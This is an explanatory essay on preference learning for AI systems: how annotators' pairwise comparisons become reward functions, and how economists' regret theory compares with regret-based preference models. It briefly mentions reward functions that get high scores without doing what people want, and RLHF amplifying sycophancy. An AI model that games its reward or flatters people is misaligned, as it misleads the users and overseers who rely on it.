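# Modeling annotators as regret-sensitive decision makers in preference learning

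## How people's comparisons become a reward function

Preference learning is a family of methods for giving a computer program an objective that nobody knows how to write down. People called annotators say which of two behaviours, or two answers to the same question, is better. An algorithm uses many of these choices to infer a reward, a numerical score that would explain them, and a second algorithm trains the program to earn as much reward as possible. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

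Inferring a reward function from people's choices requires an assumption about how they choose. A preference model expresses that assumption as a formula for the probability that an annotator prefers one item to another, given a reward function. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed a model in which annotators lean towards the behaviour with less "regret", meaning the expected value lost by departing from optimal action. Economists and psychologists already had theories of regret, dating from the early 1980s, which use the word for the feeling that another choice would have turned out better. The two ideas may have more in common than the name, and comparing them takes a little reinforcement learning and a little decision theory.

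### From labels to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. Its motivating example is a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express that goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. People also cannot easily demonstrate the task for a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own. But they can often recognise good behaviour, and in some domains they find it easier to compare two examples than to give either one an absolute score.

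As the program in training acts in its environment, software records its behaviour and shows an annotator two short video clips from the record, each one or two seconds long in the 2017 experiments. The annotator picks one, marks them as equal, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the pair drops out of the data. A neural network assigns a reward to every step, and training adjusts the network so that the clips' total rewards agree with the labels as closely as possible. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the program to collect this predicted reward. The program's new behaviour supplies new clips, and all these processes run at the same time.

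Learning a reward function from comparisons takes little human effort. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior for which a reward would be hard to write by hand.

With language models, the segment is usually a single step in which the conversation so far is the situation and the whole response is one action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that pairwise comparison is still common for these models, and warns against treating the labels as ground truth. The labels are judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, and an annotator may prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

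### Reward, value and advantage in a corridor

In a simple example, a corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right, with an exit in cell 0 and a robot in one of the others. The robot's state is the cell it is in, and its actions are a step left and a step right. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the exit ends the task, so the robot does best by leaving quickly. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

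The optimal value of a state, V*, is the total reward expected from that state onward under the best policy. In cell 3 it is −3, because the exit is three steps away and each step has a reward of −1. Q* is the total reward expected from taking a given action in a state and behaving optimally afterwards. A step left from cell 3 has a reward of −1 and puts the robot in cell 2, so Q* is −1 + (−2) = −3. A step right has the same reward but puts the robot in cell 4, so Q* is −1 + (−4) = −5. The optimal advantage, A*, is Q* minus V*. It is 0 for the step left and −2 for the step right, because the step right wastes one step and requires another to undo it. No action has a positive optimal advantage, because V* equals the Q* of the best action.

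Two segments both start in cell 3. The robot takes two steps left to cell 1 in the first segment and two steps right to cell 5 in the second. The partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside a segment, is −2 for both, but the optimal advantages sum to 0 for the first and −4 for the second. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) draw the same contrast on a grid in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, and they suspect that their readers will prefer the segment that heads for the goal. They define a segment's regret as the negative of its summed optimal advantages, so the regret is 0 for the first segment here and 4 for the second.

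### The logistic model

People are not perfectly consistent, so a preference model has to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The usual choice is the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists will recognise it as a binary logit. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

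The formula does not specify what the score is. Using partial return as the score gives the partial return model, and Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that nearly all the recent work they surveyed assumed this model. For the two corridor segments, the partial return model gives a probability of 0.5 that the annotator picks the segment heading for the exit. If the score is instead the sum of optimal advantages, the same formula gives 0.98.

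The algorithm looks for the reward function that minimizes the total cross-entropy loss. Each label adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.98 adds 0.02 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.02 adds 3.9, so confident mistakes increase the loss heavily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Christiano and colleagues modified the model by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people still make slips even when one clip is far better than the other.

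Since only differences matter, the labels cannot determine the overall level of reward. Knox and colleagues show that this can change which behavior is best. If we add 2 to every reward in the corridor, a step earns +1 instead of −1. Both segments gain 4, so the difference between them stays the same and the partial return model assigns every label the same probability as before. But a robot that earns +1 per step does best by never leaving, which reverses the goal, and no comparison of equally long segments would reveal the change. Researchers often avoid the problem by giving every run of a task the same length.

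### Clean data, wrong reward

Suppose that annotators in the corridor judge by lost value, and that their choices follow a logistic model exactly over millions of pairs from the middle cells. They pick two steps left over two steps right 98% of the time. An analyst who fits the partial return model to these labels must infer totals that differ by 4, so a step left has to be worth 2 more than a step right. One reward that fits is 0 for left and −2 for right, but the true reward is −1 for either. The annotators weren't careless, and more data would only make the analyst more certain that a step left is worth more.

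This does no harm in the original corridor, where the robot collects a total of 0 by walking to the exit and cannot do better. Knox and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper that exact optimal advantages, used as rewards, always leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. The problem appears if we wall up cell 0 and move the exit to cell 6. A robot trained afresh on the true reward walks right, but one trained on the fitted reward stays where it is, because it can push left against the wall forever for a reward of 0, while each step towards the new exit earns it −2. The fitted reward encodes the location of the old exit as well as the goal. This is a serious defect because people mostly infer a reward, rather than copy behaviour, so that they can use it in new surroundings.

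How bad such errors can get depends on the assumptions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied learning from demonstrations, which is closely related to learning from comparisons. They proved that for any continuous-action task and any dataset, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but who causes a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible. This demonstrator is contrived to behave oddly at exactly the actions in the data. Under a smoothness condition, however, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the person. Roughly, the condition requires that once increasing a reward parameter has made an action less likely, increasing it further cannot make the action more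 likely again. Many natural biases satisfied this condition in their experiments, but they also found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), modeling a person's irrationality wrongly caused far more error in the inferred reward than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond the few steps they look ahead. An observer who assumes the person is nearly rational would conclude that the near reward is about as good as the far one.

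The logistic curve can also distort the learned reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four answers in two groups, with pairwise preferences that no set of scores could produce through the logistic function. People favour the first group on the weighted average of the log-odds, but the best-fitting reward scores that group lower on average. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) names two more ordinary ways real preferences depart from the model: cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and annotators who want different things. The model is still the standard assumption, even in papers such as *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) that call it limiting.

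### Expected utility and the other regrets

The corridor example involves no chance. When outcomes depend on chance, V* and Q* are averages over the possible outcomes, a way of valuing actions that comes from expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the theory using the example of an umbrella. Utility is a number that represents how much a person prefers an outcome.

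| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Each weather column is a state of the world, meaning one way the uncertain facts may turn out, and it fixes the result of every option. (Decision theorists use "state" in this sense, while reinforcement learning researchers use it for the robot's cell.) The expected utility of an option weights each result by its probability, so leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it has the higher expected utility. Many people defend expected utility theory as an account of what people should do, but it often fails to predict what they will do, which a preference model needs to predict.

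The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and unburdened, the outcomes rank as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Knox and colleagues make the same point about reward learning with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 or wins a prize with equal chances. An annotator who compares only the outcomes, and never errs, ranks the prize above safety and safety above the loss whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, so these labels don't determine which action is best.

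Two other technical quantities are also called regret. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) subtracts each payoff from the best one in its column. Taking the umbrella then has a loss of 0 in rain and 5 in dry weather, while leaving it has a loss of 5 in rain and 0 in dry weather. His minimax rule is to choose the act whose largest loss is smallest, without using probabilities. Here the two acts tie, but choosing between them with a fair coin reduces the largest expected loss to 2.5. Others had proposed calling this loss "regret", but Savage objected that the word was "charged with emotion" and might suggest that the person always finds out what they lost.

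In online learning, an algorithm chooses repeatedly among options such as slot machines. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define its cumulative regret as what the single best machine would have paid over all the rounds, minus what the algorithm earned. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses this sense within preference learning, where regret is the learner's shortfall and does not describe how annotators judge.

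A person who takes the umbrella and carries it all day in sunshine gives up nothing in expected value, because taking it was the better option, but in hindsight they are 5 worse off than if they had left it. Had they left it, they would have given up 1 in expected value but had the best outcome possible that day. When researchers write that annotators minimise "regret", which of these quantities do they mean, and do people's choices follow it?

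## Regret theory

People can foresee that they would regret carrying an umbrella through a dry day, and they may make choices to avoid such regret. David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) and a paper by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden from the same year independently turned this idea into a theory of choice. Bell started from evidence that people facing monetary gambles often fail to maximise expected utility, which was usually explained by the mental effort that consistency takes. He argued that money alone may not fully describe the outcome of a decision, since someone who learns that another option would have paid more can feel a loss beyond the financial one. Some people will give up part of their expected return to avoid that feeling.

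### From a feeling to a formula

Loomes and Sugden begin with the utility that an outcome would give a person if it simply happened to them, without any choice on their part. Suppose that the person chooses option A over option B, and that in the state of the world that comes about A gives a utility of a, while B would have given b. The experience is then worth a + R(a − b). The function R adds something for rejoicing if A has done better than B, subtracts something for regret if A has done worse, and is zero if they have done equally well. Choosing B would have been worth b + R(b − a). Writing d for the difference a − b, the net benefit of having chosen A in this state is

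φ(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

This φ is the regret function. Before the choice nobody knows which state will come about, so the person weights each state's φ by its probability p and adds up. They choose A over B if

p₁φ(a₁ − b₁) + p₂φ(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0

where a₁ and b₁ are the utilities of the two options in state 1, and so on. A sum of zero means indifference. Swapping the options only changes the sign of the sum, because φ(−d) = −φ(d): whatever counts for A counts equally against B.

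If φ is linear, with φ(d) = kd and k > 0, the sum is k times the difference in expected utility between A and B, so the rule reduces to expected utility theory. This is the case whenever R is linear, so a person whose regret is proportional to what they missed makes the same choices as a person who feels none.

Regret alters choices only when φ is nonlinear. Loomes and Sugden assume that φ is convex for positive differences, so one large difference counts for more than two differences half its size. The curvature does not affect the choice in the umbrella example, because taking the umbrella is 5 better in rain and 5 worse in dry weather. The sum is 0.6φ(5) − 0.4φ(5), which is positive for any increasing φ.

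### Two lopsided gambles

Curvature matters when the gaps differ in size. One convex example is φ(x) = x|x|, which squares the gap and keeps its sign. The two gambles below have payoffs in units of utility, and the alternative to each is a sure 0, so the gap in every state equals the payoff.

| | Payoffs | Expected utility | Regret score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely small win | +1 with probability 0.9, −8 with probability 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 64 = −5.5 | Refuse |
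| Long shot | +8 with probability 0.1, −1 with probability 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 × 64 − 0.9 × 1 = +5.5 | Accept |

Someone who maximised expected utility would make the opposite choice both times. The regret-averse person refuses the likely small win because they picture losing 8 when they could have had 0, and accepts the long shot because they picture turning it down and missing the 8. Taking the likely small win is like going without insurance, which saves the premium in most years and is very expensive in a few, while taking the long shot is like buying a lottery ticket. Many people insure their homes and also play the lottery. This is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that extra money matters less the richer one is, since someone who fitted that assumption would buy the insurance but never the ticket.

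Slight curvature is enough to produce this. If we raise the gap to a power k instead of squaring it, the person turns down the likely small win once 8^k exceeds 9, at a k of about 1.06. The squared form also slightly simplifies Loomes and Sugden's φ by leaving out the plain difference d. Including d changes the two scores to −5.4 and +5.4.

### Why the pairing of outcomes matters

Comparing two options under expected utility theory requires knowing only each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities. Regret theory also requires knowing which outcomes occur in the same state, because a person can only regret missing what the other option would have given in the state that occurred. An example with three options and equally likely states shows this difference.

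| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each option gives 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so a person who cares only about probabilities is indifferent among them. A regret-sensitive person with φ(x) = x|x|, however, chooses A over B, because the comparison gives (−1 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2/3. A's advantage of 2 in state 3 outweighs its disadvantages of 1 in the other two states. Comparing B with C and C with A gives the same three differences in a different order, so the person also chooses B over C and C over A. This cycle violates transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

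Other choices of φ besides squaring also produce cycles. For any three utilities in place of 1, 2 and 3, with a gap of g between the lowest and the middle one and a gap of h between the middle and the highest, each of the three comparisons scores φ(g + h) − φ(g) − φ(h), divided by 3. A positive score gives a cycle, and a negative score gives a cycle in the other direction. The only increasing φ that makes the score zero for every g and h is linear, so within this rule any departure from expected utility produces cycles. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, reach the same conclusion for a wider class of regret-based preferences.

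The mathematician Peter Fishburn gives a similar example in *Nontransitive Preferences*, with four equally likely states and prizes of $7,000, $8,000, $9,000 and $10,000 rotated among four options. Each option beats the next by $1,000 in three states and loses to it by $3,000 in the fourth. Some people will prefer the option that wins in three states, so their preferences will cycle in one direction. A convex φ describes the others, whose preferences will cycle in the opposite direction because they fear the severe regret of holding $7,000 when they could have had $10,000.

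Pairing can even make people choose an option with a worse distribution. Adding 0.1 to every payoff of B in the table above makes it give 1.1, 2.1 or 3.1 with equal probability. B is then at least as likely as A to reach any given level, and more likely to reach some, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. But A still beats B, by (−1.21 − 1.21 + 3.61)/3, or about 0.4. *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory* (Quiggin, 1990) proved that regret theory in general requires such violations of dominance and doesn't merely allow them. The theory still satisfies a weaker principle. If one option does better than another in every state, all the gaps have the same sign, so the person chooses the better option.

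Cycles are one of the ordinary ways people's preferences depart from the logistic model. If the model were fitted to equal numbers of comparisons between each pair of the original A, B and C, it would give all three options the same score. It would then predict a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, even though the annotator is perfectly predictable.

### Fishburn's general form

Loomes and Sugden's φ depends only on the difference between two utilities. Fishburn used a more general function φ(x, y) of the outcomes themselves, so a gap of a given size may matter more at one level of wealth than at another. The function must be skew-symmetric, meaning φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). To compare two lotteries, the person averages φ over every pairing of a prize from one with a prize from the other, weighting each pair by the product of the two probabilities. Mathematicians call this skew-symmetric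 bilinear (SSB) utility, and Fishburn credits Kreweras with first describing it in 1961. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) points out that SSB utility becomes ordinary expected utility if φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

This version uses only the lotteries' probabilities and treats the draws as separate, so it would make the person indifferent between A, B and C above. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) brought the states back into the model. The person applies φ to what the options give in each state and averages over the states, which is the regret rule with the more general φ. *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (Fishburn, 1989) shows how close this rule is to orthodox theory. Savage had derived expected utility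 from a short list of axioms about preference. Fishburn obtained the state-by-state rule by weakening the axiom that preferences form an ordering and stating one of Savage's other principles as an explicit axiom. The person still has ordinary probabilities that add up to 1, and gives up only the idea that each option has a worth independent of what it is compared with.

This mathematics contains no term for emotion, and other psychological accounts lead to much the same formula. In salience theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed in 2012, people give extra attention to states in which the options differ sharply. *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk* (2019) shows that Loomes and Sugden's original theory is a special case of salience theory, which is itself a special case of the broader regret theory they published in 1987. Choices that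 fit a convex φ are therefore weak evidence that a person anticipated regret, because the person may just have focused on the states in which the options differed most.

### The Allais paradox and preference reversals

Regret theory attracted economists partly because it accounted for well-known violations of expected utility theory. The most famous is Maurice Allais's 1953 paradox. In one version, a person chooses between a million for certain and a gamble with a top prize of five million, and a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the payoff. Let the utilities be 0 for nothing, 1 for one million and 1.2 for five million.

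| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |

Many people choose a certain one million over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. In a second problem they choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, and many of the same people choose the five million. The second problem is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options. This cannot change the choice of anyone who maximises expected utility, because it lowers both expected utilities by the same amount. If nothing has a utility of 0, one million has 1 and five million has 1.2, such a person takes the gamble both times, because its expected utility is 1.01 against 1 in the first problem and 0.12 against 0.11 in the second.

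With φ(x) = x|x|, the safe option's score in the first problem is 0.01 × 1 − 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.006, so the person chooses the safe option. If they chose the risky option and drew ticket 1, they would have given up a certain million, and this large gap outweighs the small ones on tickets 2 to 11.

For the second problem, Loomes and Sugden assumed in 1982 that a separate draw settles each lottery. There is a 9.9% chance that only the one-million lottery wins, with a gap of 1, and an 8.9% chance that only the five-million lottery wins, with a gap of 1.2. Squaring each gap and multiplying by its probability gives 0.099 for the one-million lottery and 0.128 for the five-million lottery. The 1.1% chance that both win barely matters, so the person takes the five-million lottery, and the same φ produces the popular choice in both problems.

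Suppose instead that a single ticket settles both lotteries in the second problem, as in the table but with zeros in the last column. The two options tie on tickets 12 to 100, as they did when both paid a million, so those tickets again contribute φ(0) = 0. The score is still 0.006, and the person stays with the safer option. Regret theory therefore implies that the paradox should appear with separate draws and vanish with a shared one. Expected utility theory and any other theory based only on probabilities rule out this difference, which made regret theory unusually easy to test.

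Preference reversals are another old puzzle. People often choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, but ask a higher price when selling the second. *Preference Reversal* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1989) argues that this may reflect a cycle in preferences. Take three equally likely states, a modest bet that pays (6, 6, 0), a large bet that pays (10, 0, 0), and a sure 4. With the squared φ, the modest bet beats the large one by 36 to 16, the large bet beats the sure 4 by 36 to 32, and the sure 4 beats the modest bet by 16 to 8. If people price a bet at the sure amount they would swap for it, someone with these preferences prices the large bet at about 4.1 and the modest one at about 3.5, but still chooses the modest bet when offered both.

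On the regret account, the person has stable but cyclic preferences, and the cycle should appear even if nobody asks for a price. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) reject this account and conclude that most reversals arise because people overprice bets with small chances of large payoffs. Asking for a price in money draws attention to the money prizes, so payoffs weigh more heavily in pricing than in choosing. If they are right, we can learn from reversals how pricing a bet differs from choosing one, but little about regret.

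### When nobody reveals the other outcome

Regret requires comparing a choice with its alternative, but people may never get the information to do so. Someone who turns down a job seldom finds out how it would have gone. In *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983), Bell considers people who would pay a premium to avoid consequences that leave them regretting their decision, including when they never learn the result of the alternative they rejected.

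The long shot from earlier, which wins 8 with probability 0.1 and loses 1 otherwise, shows why this should change choices. Suppose the person feels regret equal to the square of any shortfall but no rejoicing, which gives φ(d) = d + d|d|. Taking the gamble is worth its expected utility of −0.1 minus expected regret of 0.9, or −1.0. Declining it and then hearing the result is worth 0 − 0.1 × 64 = −6.4, so the person gambles. But if they would never hear the result after declining, and unknown results cause no regret, declining is worth 0 and they decline.

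The assumption that unknown results cause no regret is probably too strong, because people can imagine a missed prize without seeing it. Even a partial effect of expected feedback on choice conflicts with expected utility theory, under which a result should not influence a decision if it arrives afterwards and changes nothing the person can do or receive. Such an effect also distinguishes regret from mere attention to large payoff differences, because telling people in advance whether they will learn the rejected option's result changes only what they will know afterwards.

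### More than two options

The rule as stated covers pairs, which are what annotators usually compare. It does not determine a choice when A, B and C are all available, because each loses to one of the others. A natural extension is to compare the chosen option with the best outcome that any available option would have given in that state. Quiggin (1994), in *Regret Theory with General Choice Sets*, derived the form of the theory for larger sets from a requirement of non-manipulability. Roughly, adding an option that is worse than another available one in every state should not change a person's choice.

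Under this extension, an option that a person would never pick can still change what they do pick. Suppose that two states are equally likely and that someone minimises the average squared shortfall from the best available outcome in each state. Given a steady option worth (2, 2) and an uneven one worth (0, 3), they choose the steady one, because its average is 0.5 and the uneven one's is 2. Now add a wild option worth (−20, 8). They would not choose it, since its average is 242, but it raises the best available outcome in the second state from 3 to 8. The steady option's average rises to 18 and the uneven one's only to 14.5, so they switch to the uneven option. An extra option that can be ignored does no harm to someone who maximises expected utility, but Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, studies people who foresee such effects and would therefore rather have fewer options.

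Becker and colleagues note that even when SSB preferences cycle, the minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that some lottery over the available options is at least as good as any other. With A, B and C, the person can give each option a one in three chance. Compared with A, for example, this lottery ties when it produces A, loses by 2/3 when it produces B and wins by 2/3 when it produces C, so the average difference is zero.

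### Whether cyclic choices can be rational

Loomes and Sugden offered their theory as both an account of rational choice and a description of how people choose. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, bases the argument on David Hume's view that reason serves desires and cannot judge them. On this view, regret is a feeling like any other, and if a person would suffer from missing a prize, it is no more irrational to consider that suffering than to consider the price.

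Economists have traditionally objected that cyclic preferences make a person easy to exploit. Someone who holds A in the earlier table will pay 0.1 to swap it for C, another 0.1 to swap C for B, and another 0.1 to swap B for A, leaving them with A again and 0.3 poorer in every state. Economists call this a money pump because repeating the offers would eventually bankrupt the person. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), show that a person who follows their extended rule neither cycles forever nor gets exploited in this way. The pump works on a person who treats each swap as a new choice between two options. Once they realise that they can choose among all three, by symmetry they have no reason to pay for any of them. The argument offers less protection to a person who doesn't foresee the whole sequence.

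A deeper dispute concerns what the person is choosing between. Sugden imagines a woman called Cathy who chooses f over g, g over h, and h over f. These choices seem contradictory if the options are just f, g and h. But if regret matters to her, the option she takes in the first choice is "f, having turned down g", and the option she rejects in the third is "f, having turned down h", which is a different experience. Her three choices then involve six different experiences, so they are not inconsistent.

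A defender of expected utility can accept all this and reply that if the full description removes the inconsistency, Cathy's preferences were transitive all along, and economists only have to count regret as part of the consequence. Bell himself thought that expected utility theory with regret built in might be a more convincing guide to what people should do. Sugden answers that Savage's version of the theory doesn't allow regret to be counted this way. Savage's proof that people have utilities requires that any consequence can be paired with any state, and that a person can face a choice between any two of the resulting acts. But nobody can face a choice between "f, having turned down g" and "f, having turned down h", because a person who has either in prospect is already in a particular choice situation.

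If the defender leaves regret out of the description of consequences, there is no good reason to expect a rational person's choices to be transitive, because the description omits something the person cares about. If the defender includes regret, transitivity is easy to satisfy, but Savage's argument no longer shows that the person must maximise expected utility. Sugden's reply is effective against the claim that Savage's axioms are requirements of rationality. It is less effective against someone who thinks people should get over regret about decisions that were sound at the time, and who would advise Cathy accordingly.

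Fishburn rejected transitivity as a requirement on more general grounds, writing in 1991 that he had long ago "ceased to understand why it should be a cornerstone of normative decision theory". He thought that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings, and regret is only one possible source. He describes a 1954 study in which 62 college students compared three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The first partner was better than the second on two of the three qualities, as was the second than the third and the third than the first, and 17 students had cyclic preferences that followed this pattern. Condorcet pointed out in 1785 that majority voting among three people can cycle in the same way even when each voter's preferences are transitive.

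Hume's standard allows one criticism of regret-averse choice, because he accepted that a feeling can be unreasonable when it rests on a false belief. A person might accept the long shot because they expect to be miserable if they miss the prize. If they would have gotten over it within an hour, they accepted an unfavorable gamble because of a mistaken prediction about their own feelings.

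## Experimental tests of regret theory

The evidence bears on three claims: that people feel regret, that they anticipate it when they choose, and that it changes their choices in the form Loomes and Sugden proposed. These claims are separate because people can regret a decision without having foreseen the regret, and can foresee regret without choosing in the way φ describes. Psychologists have found strong support for the first claim and moderate support for the second. Economists have tested the third for four decades and have generally found less support for it as their experiments have become better controlled.

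### Regret as a feeling

People mostly regret results they think they brought about. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) describes experiments in which a decision maker reached a poor result either by choosing or through a random procedure. Participants attributed more regret to the choosers. When other researchers asked people about their biggest regrets, fewer than 5% of the regrets concerned events beyond the person's control.

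Regret also differs from disappointment. Zeelenberg and his colleagues asked people to recall a time they felt either intense regret or intense disappointment and to rate the experience on nine-point scales. Those who recalled regret reported a stronger urge to kick themselves (7.1 versus 5.2) and to correct their mistake (6.8 versus 4.9). Some of this gap may come from the meaning of the words, since participants looked for a memory that fit the label they were given.

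An experiment with a bargaining game avoids that problem. Each participant proposed how to split a sum such as 100 Dutch guilders with a responder, who could accept the offer or reject it and leave both players with nothing. The responder was in fact a computer program, which accepted the offer and revealed how much less it would have taken. Participants who had offered 10 guilders too much felt more regret than those who had offered 2 too much, and they offered less to the next responder. The difference in second offers disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much regret people reported. But someone who overpays by 10 guilders also learns that responders may accept low offers, which is a good reason to offer less even without regret.

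One well-known finding fits the theory badly. In 1982, Kahneman and Tversky told participants about two stockbrokers who had lost a lot of money, one by making a trade and the other by deciding not to make one. Nearly everyone thought the broker who had traded would feel more regret. In Loomes and Sugden's formula, regret depends only on what a person got and what they would have got by choosing differently, so two brokers who missed out on the same amount should feel equal regret.

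### Cycles of choice

For some payoffs, regret theory predicts that a person with a convex φ will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden looked for such cycles in an experiment published in 1991. *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015) reports that about 20% of the response patterns were cycles, more of them in the predicted direction than in the opposite one.

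The rate of cycles alone is weak evidence, because three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways and two of these are cycles, so a person who answered at random would cycle 25% of the time. The direction of the cycles is more interesting, but errors can also make one direction more common. Someone who really prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but errs on 10% of choices, would show the predicted cycle 8.1% of the time, because it takes only one error, choosing C over A. The reverse cycle takes two errors and would appear 0.9% of the time. Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, notes that later researchers attributed the early cycles to this kind of noise.

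Another difficulty is that the early experiments gave everyone the same options. Whether a set of payoffs should produce a cycle depends on how much a person values each amount of money, which varies from person to person. Baillon and colleagues therefore tailored the options to each of their 54 participants, all students in Rotterdam.

They first constructed a sequence of increasing prizes for each person. They used a series of choices to find the prize x that made a one in three chance of x, with €11 otherwise, as attractive as a one in three chance of €20, with €16 otherwise. The average x was €33. They then replaced the €20 with x to find the next prize, and continued in this way up to a prize that averaged about €90. Each increase makes up for the same loss, from €16 to €11 in the other event. Under regret theory, the steps between neighbouring prizes are therefore equal in utility,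 even if they are unequal in euros.

With the rungs numbered from 0 (the €20) to 5, one of the 14 sets of options looked like this:

| | Event 1 (1/3) | Event 2 (1/3) | Event 3 (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | rung 4 | rung 4 | rung 2 |
| B | rung 2 | rung 5 | rung 3 |
| C | rung 3 | rung 3 | rung 4 |

A is two rungs better than B in event 1 and one rung worse in each of the others. Likewise, B is two rungs better than C in event 2, and C is two rungs better than A in event 3, with each one rung worse in the other events. Anyone with a convex φ should therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, however quickly their marginal utility of money falls.

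Only 6% to 20% of participants cycled in one direction or the other, depending on the set, and neither direction was clearly more common. When Baillon and colleagues simulated people who followed regret theory but made errors, the simulated people cycled more than 25% of the time under every assumption they tried, and about half the time under the more realistic ones. Across all participants, having a more convex φ did not make the predicted cycle more likely. Among those whose φ was clearly curved, the direction of the cycles did follow the curvature, but nobody in that group cycled more than three times.

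If φ had caused the cycles observed in 1991, options tailored to each person should have produced more cycles. Errors and the way the older experiments displayed their options therefore look like a better explanation. Baillon and colleagues guarded against display effects by always showing the same number of events and never using a prize of zero.

Real cycles can also have other causes. *Cycling with Rules of Thumb* reports strong evidence of a different cycle that follows from Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory, in which people simplify their options before valuing them. A cycle in someone's choices is therefore not enough to show that they were trying to avoid regret.

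### Measuring the shape of φ

Baillon and colleagues also used the ladder to measure φ directly. Each participant weighed a one-rung advantage with probability p against a gap of some other size with probability 1 − p. If one rung with probability 3/4 exactly balances a gap of g rungs with probability 1/4, then φ(g) is three times φ(1). In that case, g is 3 if φ is linear and less than 3 if φ is convex, because a convex φ gives large gaps disproportionate weight.

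The researchers excluded four participants who seemed confused. Of the other 50, 35 had a convex φ and 15 had a concave one. A power curve fitted to everyone's answers together had an exponent of 1.67, where 1 would be linear. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue made similar measurements in *A quantitative measurement of regret theory* (2010), and Loewenfeld reports that most participants in that study also had a convex φ.

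This is weaker support for regret theory than it looks, because people with a convex φ do not cycle. The later version of prospect theory offers an explanation. In it, people value each option separately, so they do not cycle, but they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Suppose a person feels no regret but treats a 75% chance as 60% and a 25% chance as 40%. For them, a gap of one rung with a weight of 0.6 balances a gap of 1.5 rungs with a weight of 0.4. An analyst who assumes the person uses the true probabilities will conclude that a gap of 1.5 counts three times as much as a gap of 1, and so will find a strongly convex φ.

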